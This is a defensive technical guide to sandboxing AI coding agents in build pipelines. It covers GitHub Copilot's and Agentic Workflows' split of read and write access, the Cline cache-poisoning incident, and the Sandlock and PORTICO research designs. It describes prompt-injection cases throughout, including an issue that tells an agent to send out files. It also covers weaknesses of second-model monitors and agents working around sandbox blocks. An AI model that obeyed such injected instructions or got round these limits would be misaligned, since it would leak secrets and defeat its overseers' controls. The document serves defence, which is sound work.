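Secrets also reach agents by accident, in files that nobody thinks of as credential stores. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found an average of 150 secrets per laptop in its beta program. Express Computer's *Developer laptops are the credential store attackers are picking through in 2026* quotes GitGuardian's chief executive as saying that 40% of the secrets were in AI tools' folders and logs. Companies in the program may have more secrets on their laptops than most, and GitGuardian has a financial interest in the problem, but NVIDIA's testers found credentials in similar places.

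Test fixtures, the sample data that tests load, are easier to overlook. Developers often make them by recording a real exchange with a service. When an agent records the exchange behind a credential proxy, the saved request contains only the placeholder, but the saved reply may still contain a new login token or a customer's details. Docker's proxy masks a secret in a reply only if the developer registered it as a custom secret and the proxy added it to that request. Even then, the proxy can miss a secret that the service has split up or transformed.

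Fixtures should therefore come from a test account with invented data. A scanner can catch some of the secrets that still get through. *GitGuardian's Mixin Kit extends Docker Sandboxes for safer AI coding* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a kit that checks prompts, tool actions and outputs for secrets. Because an agent may be able to tamper with a scanner in its own sandbox, the team should scan the finished change again after it leaves the microVM.

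If a real key reaches a shared repository, deleting the line doesn't remove the key, because git keeps the old version in its history. The team should revoke the key before cleaning up the history.

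## How GitHub separates building from writing to the repository

An agent that can only read a repository needs another program to submit its finished change. GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, offers two products that restrict an agent's write access to different degrees. Copilot cloud agent can write to one branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main code until somebody merges it. GitHub Agentic Workflows gives its agent no write access, and separate jobs do all the writing.

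Both products use GitHub Actions, the company's build service. Workflow files in a repository specify which jobs Actions starts after an event such as a push or a new issue, and each job runs on a machine called a runner.

### One task given to Copilot

A developer can assign Copilot an issue that describes a bug. Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. Each task that runs on one of GitHub's own runners gets a fresh virtual machine.

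GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* describes a file, `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, that lists setup commands to run before the agent starts, such as `npm ci`. If one of them fails, GitHub skips the rest and starts the agent anyway. A team therefore shouldn't use a setup command to apply a security restriction, because the agent would start without the restriction if that command or an earlier one failed.

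The agent can access only the secrets that an administrator has stored for agents. According to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, it has no access to Actions secrets, where teams usually keep their publishing and deployment keys. Agent secrets reach the run as environment variables, so they should generally grant no more than read-only access to a private package server. The agent also has a GitHub token, which GitHub limits by default to the repository where the agent is working.

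When Copilot has a fix, it can't run `git push` itself and can only request a simple push to a single branch. This is normally a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`, or an existing one if somebody asked for help with a change already under way. Copilot then opens a draft pull request, which it can't approve or merge. The developer who requested the work can't approve it either. Otherwise, a developer on a team that requires a second person's approval could get around the rule by having Copilot write the code.

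A push to a pull request would normally start the project's workflows, which may have access to Actions secrets. By default, the workflows wait until someone with write access reviews the change and clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub tells reviewers to watch for edits to the workflow files in particular. The workflows also run tests and build scripts from elsewhere in the branch, so any edited code in those runs with the same secrets.

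Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this approval off, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Turning approval off is reasonable if the workflows that run on pull requests have no secrets and only a read-only token. Otherwise, waiting for approval is a fairly small inconvenience, since Copilot can already build and test the code on its own runner.

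Copilot sessions can also run in a cloud sandbox, a lighter environment that was still in preview in June 2026. When a user stops a session there, GitHub saves its files and environment variables and restores them when the user returns. This helps with long tasks, but the user should delete the session when the task is done.

### Where Copilot's firewall stops

A firewall limits Copilot's internet access by default. Its recommended allowlist covers the public package registries for most popular languages, several container registries, and Linux package servers. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that made the request. Reviewers should read these warnings because an unexpected address may be the first sign of a prompt injection.

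GitHub says that the firewall is not a comprehensive security solution and documents three limits:

- It covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, and not MCP servers or setup steps.
- It works only inside the GitHub Actions environment.
- A sophisticated attack may bypass it.

The firewall doesn't apply during the setup phase, and this gap matters most for build work. Projects usually install their packages during setup, when the agent's secrets are already in the environment. A package infected by something like the November npm worm could read those secrets and send them anywhere.

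The recommended allowlist is also broad for a run that handles private code, because it includes public registries, which accept uploads. An organization can turn the list off, allow only its own package mirror, and stop repositories from adding entries. GitHub (2026) put enforceable network limits for runners on its roadmap for the year, which suggests that it sees the current firewall as a stopgap.

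### An agent that can only ask

GitHub Agentic Workflows has been in public preview since 11 June 2026. GitHub (2026) describes it as a way to automate jobs such as sorting issues, investigating failed builds and updating documentation. The author writes the task in ordinary English, in a file that also contains settings, and a compiler turns the file into an Actions workflow. The settings for an agent that proposes bug fixes could include these lines:

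```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
```

The agent may read the code, and the workflow may open one pull request on its behalf. By default, the compiler runs in strict mode and rejects a file that gives the agent itself write permission.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a sequence of jobs. The first jobs check who triggered the workflow and clean up the text the agent will read, for example by removing links to unapproved sites. The agent's job then runs in a container on the runner, with a read-only connection to GitHub. A credential proxy in another container holds the key for the model. The agent's other traffic goes through a firewall that allows only listed domains.

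When the agent wants to change something on GitHub, it calls a tool that only records the request. Simplified, a request looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "create_pull_request",
  "title": "Fix leap-year dates",
  "body": "Corrects the date parser and adds a test."
}
```

The agent's request comes with a patch file containing the code changes. After the agent stops, ordinary programs check the request against the workflow's settings. They reject types of change that the settings don't list, enforce the maximum number of changes, and remove known secrets and unwanted links. A separate job then gives the request and the patch to a second model, which looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. Like the agent, this job has no write access, and it can only pass the work or stop the workflow.

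If the work passes, a final job carries out the request. Its token allows only the requested type of change, so a job that posts a comment can write to issues but not to code. On GitHub's own runners, each job gets its own virtual machine, and the write token never reaches the machine where the agent ran.

### When the agent obeys a malicious instruction

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says that the company designed the system assuming that an agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. The design can therefore be judged by what happens after a prompt injection succeeds. The table compares this design with a simpler workflow in which the agent holds a write token.

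| Instruction the agent obeys | Agent with a write token | Separate read and write jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Push code to the main branch | Works unless branch rules block it | Fails, because the agent can't write |
| Delete a release | Works if the token allows it | Fails unless the author listed that operation |
| Open hundreds of issues | Works | Stops at the author's limit |
| Post private code in a public comment | Works | Can work if the agent can read the code and may comment |
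| Hide a flaw in a bug fix | Works | Reaches the reviewer unless the second model catches it |

The first three rows don't depend on any model's judgment. The agent can put anything in the request, but the author chose the permitted operations before the run started, and the agent can't change them. The write job acts on behalf of an untrusted program, which makes it a potential confused deputy, but it accepts only a few fixed kinds of request instead of arbitrary commands. It has to stay that simple, because if a team added a step that ran the project's tests there, code from the agent's patch would run in the same job as the write token, and building would no longer be separate from writing.

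The division also limits the damage from a kernel flaw. The agent's container shares a kernel with the containers that run the firewall and hold the keys, so an agent that exploited one of the 2026 kernel flaws could take over those containers too. It would gain the model key, open internet access and any GitHub credential used for reading, but not the write token, which is on another machine.

The division helps least with read access. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a weakness disclosed in July 2026 in which an agent with read access to private repositories could reveal their contents in a public comment. An agent that answers the public should therefore be able to read only public content.

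GitHub also filters what the agent reads by who wrote it. In public repositories, the default setting hides text written by anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator. An agent that sorts bug reports from the public needs to read that text, so its developer has to relax the filter. Prompt injection is most likely in this case, so the remaining limits matter more.

#### What remains for the reviewer

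The reviewer still has to decide whether the code is right. The automatic checks can confirm that a patch came in a permitted form and contains no known secret, but not that a changed line in a login function is a genuine bug fix. The second model may detect a crude backdoor, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent and reads text that the agent produced, so an instruction that manipulated the agent may also work on the second model. GitHub has published no figures on how often the second model catches a malicious patch.

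Some files deserve more attention than their size suggests, including workflow files, build scripts, lockfiles, and the instruction files that agents read at the start of later runs. GitHub recommends a rule requiring a specific team to approve edits to agent configuration.

The arrangement adds one job for the write step and a model call for the threat check, which is little overhead for a run that already takes several minutes. The reviewer's time is the larger burden, and a team whose agents open more pull requests than people can read carefully will lose much of the protection.

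### Runners that persist between jobs

A self-hosted runner is a machine that a team manages and registers with GitHub. By default, it stays registered and takes one job after another. Teams like this setup because the tools and caches are already in place, but it weakens the separation described above. If the agent's job and the write job run on the same machine, the agent's job can leave something there that affects the write job.

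The simplest things a job can leave behind are altered files in the home directory, such as shell startup files, which the next job will load. Agentic Workflows can give the agent a writable view of the host's home directory so that ordinary tools work. This does little harm if GitHub deletes the machine afterwards, but it is a problem if the same machine later runs a release. A program can also keep running in the background and wait for a job whose credentials grant more access.

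Teams often self-host runners to give them access to the internal network. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports self-hosted runners* (2025) presented access to internal packages as the benefit. Copilot's built-in firewall doesn't work on these runners, and the agent won't start until an administrator turns the firewall off. GitHub tells teams to set up their own network controls first. A team that skips this step lets the agent reach everything the runner can, with fewer restrictions than on GitHub's machines. The rules described earlier for a package mirror and an outside firewall apply here unchanged.

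### Registering a single-use runner

GitHub recommends that Copilot use only single-use runners, which it calls ephemeral. Such a runner accepts one job, and GitHub then removes its registration. On a Linux machine with the runner software installed, the commands are:

```
./config.sh --url https://github.com/example-org/app \
  --token REGISTRATION_TOKEN --ephemeral
./run.sh
```

The registration token comes from the repository's or organization's settings, or from GitHub's API, and expires after an hour. Anyone who obtains it in that time can register their own machine and may receive jobs and the secrets those jobs use. It is safer for a program outside the runner to request a single-runner configuration from GitHub's API and pass it to `./run.sh --jitconfig`, so that the new machine never holds a token that can register other machines.

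The `--ephemeral` option controls only which jobs GitHub sends and doesn't erase anything from the machine. The team's own automation has to delete the machine after the job and start a new one from a clean image. If a script instead registered the same machine again after each job, the runners would look single-use in the list, but all the files left by earlier jobs would still be on the machine.

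Most teams use one of two tools for this. Actions Runner Controller starts each runner on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. The Runner Scale Set Client, which GitHub (2026) introduced in February, is for teams that want to build their own scaling. With Actions Runner Controller, a new runner is usually a new container on a machine that keeps running, so it shares that machine's kernel with other jobs. It is safer to run agents in a new virtual machine or microVM each time.

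An organization can also restrict Copilot to runners with a particular label. The label should belong to a group of machines that never handles releases.

### How Cline's issue sorter reached its release process

The project behind Cline, an open-source coding agent, had an automated job that ran on a fresh machine with a token that was read-only except for permission to write to issues. The job still put the project's publishing credentials at risk through a shared build cache.

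GitHub Actions lets a workflow save files, such as downloaded packages, and restore them in a later run. Jobs that run on the default branch, even unrelated ones, share one set of these caches. A job can write to the cache even if it has no permission to change code. Lockfile hashes don't prevent tampering with cached files, because they cover packages as they arrive from a registry, not files that a job restores from the cache.

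On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude Code read each new issue and responded to it. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains that this workflow shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline. Somebody who misled the agent could therefore alter files that the release job would later restore and run.

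The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and gives his side in adnanthekhan's *Clinejection*. The two accounts agree on the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting job |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests tampering with the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the job within 30 minutes |
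| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every publishing credential |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Somebody publishes an unauthorized version, 2.3.0, to npm |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |

Cline's statement of 11 February was wrong. While replacing its credentials, Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page it checked showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. Trying to use the exposed token would have revealed the mistake immediately.

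Neither account proves how the token leaked. Khan considers the issue-sorting job the most obvious route but says he can't confirm it. Separating the jobs is justified either way, because that route was open for 50 days, 39 of them after Khan's report.

#### How many installs it affected

Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours, until Cline deprecated it at 19:30 UTC, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads, but Cline gives no figure. The number of affected machines could be quite different, because automated scanners also download packages and a company's mirror can pass one download on to many machines. The attack did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors, which have millions of users.

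The unauthorized version contained the normal Cline program and an install script that added OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Rizwan calls this harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. Likhith disagrees because OpenClaw can run permanently in the background with access to the shell and the user's credentials. For a build host, Likhith is closer to the truth, since an agent nobody requested should not have a shell there. Still, the same token could have allowed a more harmful attack, and Cline found no sign of stolen user data.

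Users who waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided Cline 2.3.0. Likhith also notes that Cline's earlier versions came from its automated release process with proof of origin, and 2.3.0 didn't. Cline was apparently already using short-lived publishing tokens, but they offered no protection while an old long-lived token still worked.

#### What Cline and GitHub changed

Cline removed the issue-sorting job and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Rizwan writes that giving a shell to an agent that reads public input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline also stopped using caches in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm only with short-lived tokens and checks that each old credential no longer works.

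Khan also recommends publishing nightly builds under a separate package name with its own credential. Cline's nightly and production releases used the same publishing identities, so anyone who stole a credential from the less guarded nightly job could publish a production version. With separate packages, such a theft would not have affected most users.

On 26 June 2026, GitHub made the shared cache read-only for jobs on the default branch that an outsider can trigger (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Such a job can still restore files from the cache, but if it tries to save any, it logs a warning and continues. Cline's issue-sorting job fits this description, so the new rule would have closed the path from that job to the release.

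The rule depends only on what started the job, so jobs that start on a schedule or after a push keep their write access to the cache. An agent that sorts the day's new issues every night can therefore still write to the cache, even though it reads the same text from strangers. In GitHub's published sequence for Agentic Workflows, the agent's job also saves its cache before the second model has checked anything.

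A release job should therefore not restore any cache that an agent's job can write to, and the simplest approach is to use no cache at all. The build then takes a few minutes longer, which hardly matters for a nightly job. Teams should also keep secrets out of caches in other jobs, because GitHub warns that anyone with read access to a repository can read its caches by opening a pull request.

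## How access can change with each step of a run

GitHub's separate write job keeps the write token away from the agent, but the agent's own job has the same permissions from start to finish. A build rarely needs the same access throughout. For example, it has to reach a package server to install libraries, but not to run the tests. Two research designs from 2026 narrow access as a run proceeds. Sandlock confines each stage of a task separately, and PORTICO withdraws a permission when the step that needed it ends.

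Take a small Python service that stores orders in a PostgreSQL database. An issue says that some refunds come out a cent too low, and the team gives it to an agent. The agent program runs outside a microVM and sends its shell commands in. The test database runs inside the microVM and holds invented orders. The team could set these limits:

| Step | Can read | Can write | Network | Credentials | Time limit |
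|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch packages | The lockfile | `/work/packages` | Package mirror | Read-only mirror login | 5 minutes |
| Build | `/work/app`, `/work/packages` | `/work/app/src`, `/work/app/tests`, `/work/env` | None | None | 10 minutes per command |
| Test | `/work/app`, `/work/env` | `/work/results` | Test database in the microVM | Throwaway database password | 15 minutes per command |
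| Propose the change | The finished patch | Nothing | Code server | Token that can only open a pull request | 2 minutes |

Every step can also read the system's tools and libraries, and gets an empty temporary directory. The fetch step runs once, using the lockfile from the main branch, before the agent has read the issue. The agent then alternates between building, which includes editing the code, and testing. The last step runs as a separate job on another machine.

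A program outside the microVM decides which row applies. When the agent asks for a build or a test, the program starts the command under the limits in the matching row. The agent cannot reopen the fetch step by asking. Without the time limits, a step that hangs would keep its access until somebody noticed.

### How Sandlock confines each stage

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a Linux sandbox that needs no administrator rights, containers or disk images. They assume that an attacker may have written the code inside the sandbox or the data it reads. They trust the host kernel, Sandlock's own supervisor and the agent program that starts it.

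Sandlock fixes some rules before a command starts, such as which directories the command can read. It passes these rules to Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them on its own. Other decisions depend on what the command does, such as which address it tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox.

The address is in the command's own memory, so another thread could replace it between the supervisor's check and the connection. To avoid this race, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to open the connection itself. Sandlock denies any operation it can't decide on without such a race. On kernels older than Linux 6.12, it fails to start rather than silently enforcing fewer rules.

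A task can consist of several stages connected by pipes, each with its own files, network access and resource limits. One stage can read private data without network access, while another can use the network but read only what comes through the pipe. The agent program can also supply a function that watches a running command and tightens its limits. In the Python example, that function could remove network access when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn that a matching program name is only a signal, because hostile code can rename a tool. Starting each step as a new sandboxed process is simpler and safer, provided the launcher kills any processes left over from the previous step.

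For the test database, Landlock can allow port 5432, which PostgreSQL uses, but it can't restrict the address. On a developer's laptop, the tests might then reach a real database elsewhere on the network, so the supervisor has to check each destination. In the microVM, Landlock's port rule is enough because the outside firewall allows connections only to the mirror's web port.

#### What the tests cover

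Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, and all ten came out as the policy required. Six attempts were blocked, including reading an ungranted file, contacting an unlisted host and starting too many processes, and the other four were allowed. This shows the rules work in simple cases, but nobody in the study tried to break out of the sandbox.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Starting the same command in Docker took about 44 times as long overall as starting it in Sandlock. In a run with 500 commands, starting Sandlock would take about 3 seconds in total, but starting a new Docker container each time would take more than 2 minutes. The Redis database ran at nearly the same speed in Sandlock as without it.

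Checking individual destinations takes longer. In a test that exchanged small messages, the supervisor added about 35 microseconds to each round trip. A test suite that makes 100,000 database queries might therefore take 3.5 seconds longer, which is tolerable.

Wang and Zheng didn't give agents any tasks, so their study has no figure for tasks completed. They ran Python, make, Node and pytest unmodified, after granting access to the temporary directories these tools need. That is encouraging for the example service, but many build tools are harder to run in a sandbox.

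Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through timing and similar effects), attackers who already have administrator rights, and deliberate exhaustion of shared kernel resources. After the kernel flaws of 2026, the first exclusion is too risky for a build host. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine. Sandlock works best inside a microVM, where it can separate the steps of a single run.

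Sandlock also doesn't check the data that passes between stages, so a compromised build stage can still write a misleading patch for the next stage to read. The team has to divide the task sensibly too, because Sandlock enforces whatever division they choose, even a bad one.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

An agent may need a file for ten minutes but keep access to it for two hours. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies this problem and proposes PORTICO, a monitor between the model and its tools. The attacker in this study can influence the model through repository files, issues, documentation, tool descriptions and tool output, but can't compromise the monitor or use a tool without going through it.

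PORTICO starts from a contract for the task. A simplified version for the refund bug might look like this:

```yaml
at_start:
  - path: src/refunds.py
    access: read_write
  - path: tests/test_refunds.py
    access: read_write
on_request:
  - path: src/currency.py
    access: read_write
    until: tests_pass
never:
  - path: requirements.lock
    access: write
```

Suppose the agent finds that the rounding happens in `src/currency.py`. It requests access, and PORTICO checks the request against the contract. The contract allows it, so PORTICO issues a handle, a temporary token for that file and that kind of access, which the model can use from its next turn. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the model's list of options. If the model later tries to edit the file again because of a comment in the repository, PORTICO denies the edit.

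The rule for any action comes down to this:

```
allowed now = no global ban applies
              AND the current phase permits it
              AND (the contract allowed it at the start
                   OR a live grant covers it)
```

PORTICO opens or closes a grant only in response to trusted events: the result of tests it launched itself, a signal from the program that manages the workflow, or approval from an authenticated person. It ignores any statement from the model that the job is finished or that the model still needs the file. After a grant closes, whatever the agent has already read stays in the model's context.

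#### Results with and without revocation

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model, on 68 artificial tasks, each repeated five times. The comparisons included full access, a fixed allowlist, an ordinary sandbox, and a version of PORTICO that never granted access beyond the starting set.

| Result | Full access | Fixed allowlist | Ordinary sandbox | PORTICO without grants | PORTICO |
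|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the contract, with tempting files in reach | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Repair tasks completed | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Tasks completed amid hostile or misleading text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Runs that broke the contract amid such text | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The zero violation counts show that PORTICO enforced the contracts, but not that the contracts were right, because the same contract both controlled PORTICO and defined a violation. The completion figures are more informative. A narrow policy with no way to request more access stopped most repair tasks, and allowing requests recovered most of the loss.

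To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of PORTICO that issued the same grants at the same time but never withdrew them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its grant had closed. In six further cases, a model was told to reuse an old permission to change a file, alter git data or contact a network address. PORTICO blocked all 16 attempts, and the version without revocation allowed them all.

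These tests confirm that revocation works, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission without being told to. The 14 tasks on real Python projects, such as Flask and Requests, don't show this either, because every setup completed all 14 without breaking the contract, even with full access.

Revoking access keeps agents from finishing some tasks. In a supplementary set of 42 task-model combinations, PORTICO completed 31 and the version that never revoked access completed all 42. Some grants closed too early, and some models didn't ask again. Each new grant also takes an extra model turn. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long people need to write the contracts, which could easily be the largest burden for a team with varied work.

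#### What happens inside a permitted command

PORTICO does not cover compromised kernels, sandbox escapes, hidden channels, or tools that bypass it. The last exclusion matters a great deal on a build host, because PORTICO can inspect the command `pytest` before it runs but not what the test code does afterwards. A test can open `src/currency.py` directly, without a handle from PORTICO.

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes one way to close this gap. The kernel bars the agent's process from opening even its own project files, so the process must request each read and write from a separate broker, which records them all. This makes file access slower. A build team could instead have the monitor decide when access begins and ends, and use Sandlock or a similar tool to enforce those decisions on every process. Neither Wang and Zheng nor Santos-Grueiro tested that combination, but the two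 designs complement each other well.

### Recording what a build uses

Somebody has to write the limits for each step. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an access-control system needs tools for creating its policy as well as enforcing it. They suggest inferring the policy from the user's request or having administrators write it. For build work, the team can also run the build, record what it uses, and base the limits on that record.

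In *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017) ran test suites on eight Docker containers, recorded every system call, and then allowed only those calls. Recording took less than 11 minutes per container. The filters allowed 66 to 105 system calls, while Docker's default allowed more than 300. Ordinary use of the containers triggered no false alarms, and the filters slowed them by about 2% at most.

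The same method works for files and network connections. The trial should use a reviewed commit from the main branch, with no agent involved, in a disposable microVM that holds no real secrets. These precautions matter because the recording is usually made without the limits it is meant to produce. For instance, the sandbox tool nono has a now-deprecated learning mode that displays a warning that the command runs without restrictions. If malicious code runs during the trial, its file reads and connections are added to the allowlist.

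On Linux, `strace` can record one step at a time:

```
strace -f -e trace=%file,%network -o test.log pytest
```

The `-f` option includes the programs that pytest starts. For the order service, the log would list reads from the project and the Python environment, a connection to port 5432, and writes to a `.pytest_cache` folder inside the project. The test row above doesn't allow writes to the project, so the team would move that cache to `/work/results` or turn it off.

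Someone has to edit the log before it becomes a policy. Pytest numbers its temporary folders, so a rule for the exact folder in the log would fail on the next run. The rule has to cover the parent folder. Python also looks for modules in many places where they don't exist, and most of those failed lookups need no rule.

A recording shows what a build used, which may be more than it needed. For example, a library might check for updates every time it starts. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by removing one permission at a time and running the task again. If the result still passes the functional tests, the task didn't need that permission.

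When applied to the instruction files that agents read in a repository, the method flagged all 314 files containing planted attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. It averaged 44 seconds and $0.22 per file. A team could use the same idea on a recorded policy, but a list of 30 permissions takes 31 runs. At 10 minutes per run, that would take more than five hours, so it makes sense to remove permissions in groups first.

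#### Rarely used code paths

A trial records only the code that runs during it. Suppose the order service writes a diagnostic file to `/var/tmp` when the database drops a connection, which happens in one run out of 50. The chance that ten trial runs all miss the write is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Even 100 trial runs would miss it 13% of the time. If the trial missed it, the new policy would block the write about four times a day on a build host with 200 daily runs, usually in runs where something else had already gone wrong.

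*Scaling Up* (2025), a study of Android sandboxes, explains that the accuracy of a recorded policy depends on how thoroughly the tests exercise the program. Removing permissions one at a time has the same weakness, because a permission needed only for error handling looks unnecessary if no test causes the error.

The team should therefore record failing builds, first builds with empty caches and database errors as well as a clean run. These recordings will probably still miss something, so the log should give the step, program and path or address for each blocked operation. A reviewer can then compare the request with the task. For example, the reviewer can easily approve write access to `/var/tmp` during tests, but should investigate a request for access to an SSH key.

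On an unattended host, a second model can approve or deny some of these requests. OpenAI offers this in Codex, where the second model reviews only actions that already need approval. It denies the most dangerous ones, and if the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. This is reasonable for a single exception, but a person should approve lasting changes to the policy, and the policy file should be stored where no run can edit it.

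### Builds that declare their inputs

The build tools Bazel and Nix already require a project to declare what each part of the build depends on, so the team can derive much of the read list from the project's files. The declaration also covers inputs that a particular trial didn't use.

In Bazel, the refund test might look like this:

```python
py_test(
    name = "test_refunds",
    srcs = ["tests/test_refunds.py"],
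    deps = ["//src:refunds"],
    tags = ["requires-network"],
)
```

Bazel runs each action, such as compiling a file or running a test, in a directory that contains only that action's declared inputs. If a test uses `src/currency.py` but the file isn't declared, the test normally fails, and the developer finds the omission before any agent does.

Bazel's sandbox is mainly a tool for reliable builds, and it has large gaps as a security boundary. According to Bazel's documentation, the sandbox doesn't hide the host's files, so a program that knows a file's full path can still read it. If the system doesn't support Bazel's stronger sandbox, as in an ordinary Docker container, Bazel uses a weaker one or none. A build host should request `linux-sandbox` by name so that Bazel stops with an error instead.

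Sandboxed actions can also use the network by default. VirtusLab's *Hermeticity Settings* recommends the option `--sandbox_default_allow_network=false`, which limits network access to targets with the `requires-network` tag. The tag doesn't specify a destination, so the order service still needs an outside firewall to restrict it to the test database.

Nix isolates builds more strictly. According to its manual, a sandboxed build sees only its declared dependencies, a temporary build directory, a few private system folders and any paths the administrator adds. On Linux it has no network access, except for downloads whose expected hash the project declared in advance. These rules almost exactly match the table's division between the fetch and build steps.

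Nix's sandbox is on by default only on Linux. By default, Nix also turns it off if the kernel doesn't allow it, so a build host should set `sandbox-fallback` to false. The agent's account must not be in Nix's `trusted-users` list, because membership is essentially equivalent to root access, according to the manual.

Declarations help only if the agent can't use them to grant itself access. The agent normally edits build files, so it could add the network tag or a new input. The program that sets the limits should read the declarations from the main branch and treat any additions in the agent's branch as requests. A team that already uses Bazel or Nix can take much of its policy from its existing declarations, but moving a small service with a short dependency list to either tool just for this purpose probably isn't worth the work.

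### An instruction to send a file out

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that giving an agent internet access can expose its code and secrets. The software developer Simon Willison reports OpenAI's example of an issue that looks like an ordinary bug report but contains a request for the agent to run a command that would send the latest commit to an outside website. Suppose the refund issue contains a similar request for the service's settings file, and the agent obeys.

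The agent reads the issue after the fetch step has ended, so it can no longer contact the package mirror. It runs the command as part of a build. The build row lets it read the settings file, which is in the project, but allows no network access, so the connection fails and nothing is stolen. If the instruction had been to steal an SSH key from the developer's home directory, the same row would have stopped the theft earlier, because that directory isn't on the list of readable paths.

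The agent might try again during a test, but the test row allows a connection only to the database inside the microVM. If it copies the file there, the copy disappears when the team deletes the microVM.

The agent's only remaining way to send out the contents of the settings file is to put them in its patch, which the last step will send to the code server as intended. This reveals little in a private repository, because the people who can read the pull request can already read the file. A public pull request would leak the contents, so the settings file should contain no secrets.

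#### A flaw in the proposed code

The limits in the table don't prevent the agent from making a bad change through permitted operations. For example, it might correct the rounding but also weaken the check that a refund can't exceed the original payment, either by mistake or because of an injected instruction. It edits a file it is allowed to edit, the tests pass because none of them covers that case, and the last step opens a normal pull request.

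Running the main branch's original tests against the patch in a new sandbox would show whether the agent weakened its own tests to make them pass. The reviewer still has to find any flaws that the original tests miss.

### Do narrow policies backfire?

Critics of narrow policies argue that builds will keep failing for obscure reasons until someone turns the limits off, leaving the team less protected than it would have been under a looser policy. The claim about failing builds is well supported. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent program on 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest policy removed root access, made most of the disk read-only and limited the network to a list of 205 domains.

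Under that policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by 16% to 167% across all combinations. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. Seven of the tasks had become impossible, and average success on the other 82 also fell, from 72.5% to 65.1%.

The agents rarely gave up. They ran out of time or produced wrong solutions, often after trying to work around a block. Davidovich and colleagues examined 200 runs of two tasks under the strict policy and attributed 97% of the rise in cost to workarounds, such as rebuilding a set of tools from source. Network blocks were the most common, and runs that hit one averaged 10.5 refused connections.

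Most of the loss in these results came from removing root, which a build team can avoid by using a microVM. Removing root alone lowered success on the 82 tasks to 66.9%, and the file and network limits lowered it by less than two more points. In a microVM, the team can give the agent root in the guest and keep the network limits and credentials outside, where guest root can't change them. Limits inside the guest, such as Sandlock's, are then less dependable, so the team should give root only to jobs that need it.

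Davidovich and colleagues also didn't tell the agents about the policy, so the agents discovered each limit through a bare error message. A build team can put the table in the agent's instructions and explain in the error messages how to request more access. That should prevent some wasted effort, though the study didn't test it. The study also didn't test limits on reading files, which the table relies on heavily.

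The evidence that failures lead people to switch protection off is much weaker. In the forum thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user whose keys disappear after Codex's setup phase considers storing them as ordinary environment variables, which the agent can read. In another thread, *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a user can't install private packages because the setup phase isn't receiving the necessary token. These are only anecdotes, but they describe a believable pattern in which people with work to finish look for the easiest workaround. Codex has a single option, `--yolo`, that turns off both the sandbox and the approvals.

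The critics are right to object to a policy that nobody can amend. PORTICO's completion rate was 21% without grants and 87% with them, which shows that a quick way to request more access fixes most of the problem. Developers also need an answer to those requests within minutes, and administrators should lock the setting that turns the sandbox off.

A team can also estimate how much a policy will reduce agents' success before enforcing it. In the study by Davidovich and colleagues, the success rate under the strict policy fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution. For the order service, the team can run the main branch's normal build and tests under the four rows of the table. If they pass, most agent runs should too. If they fail, the team can correct the table before an agent spends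 an hour trying to get around it.
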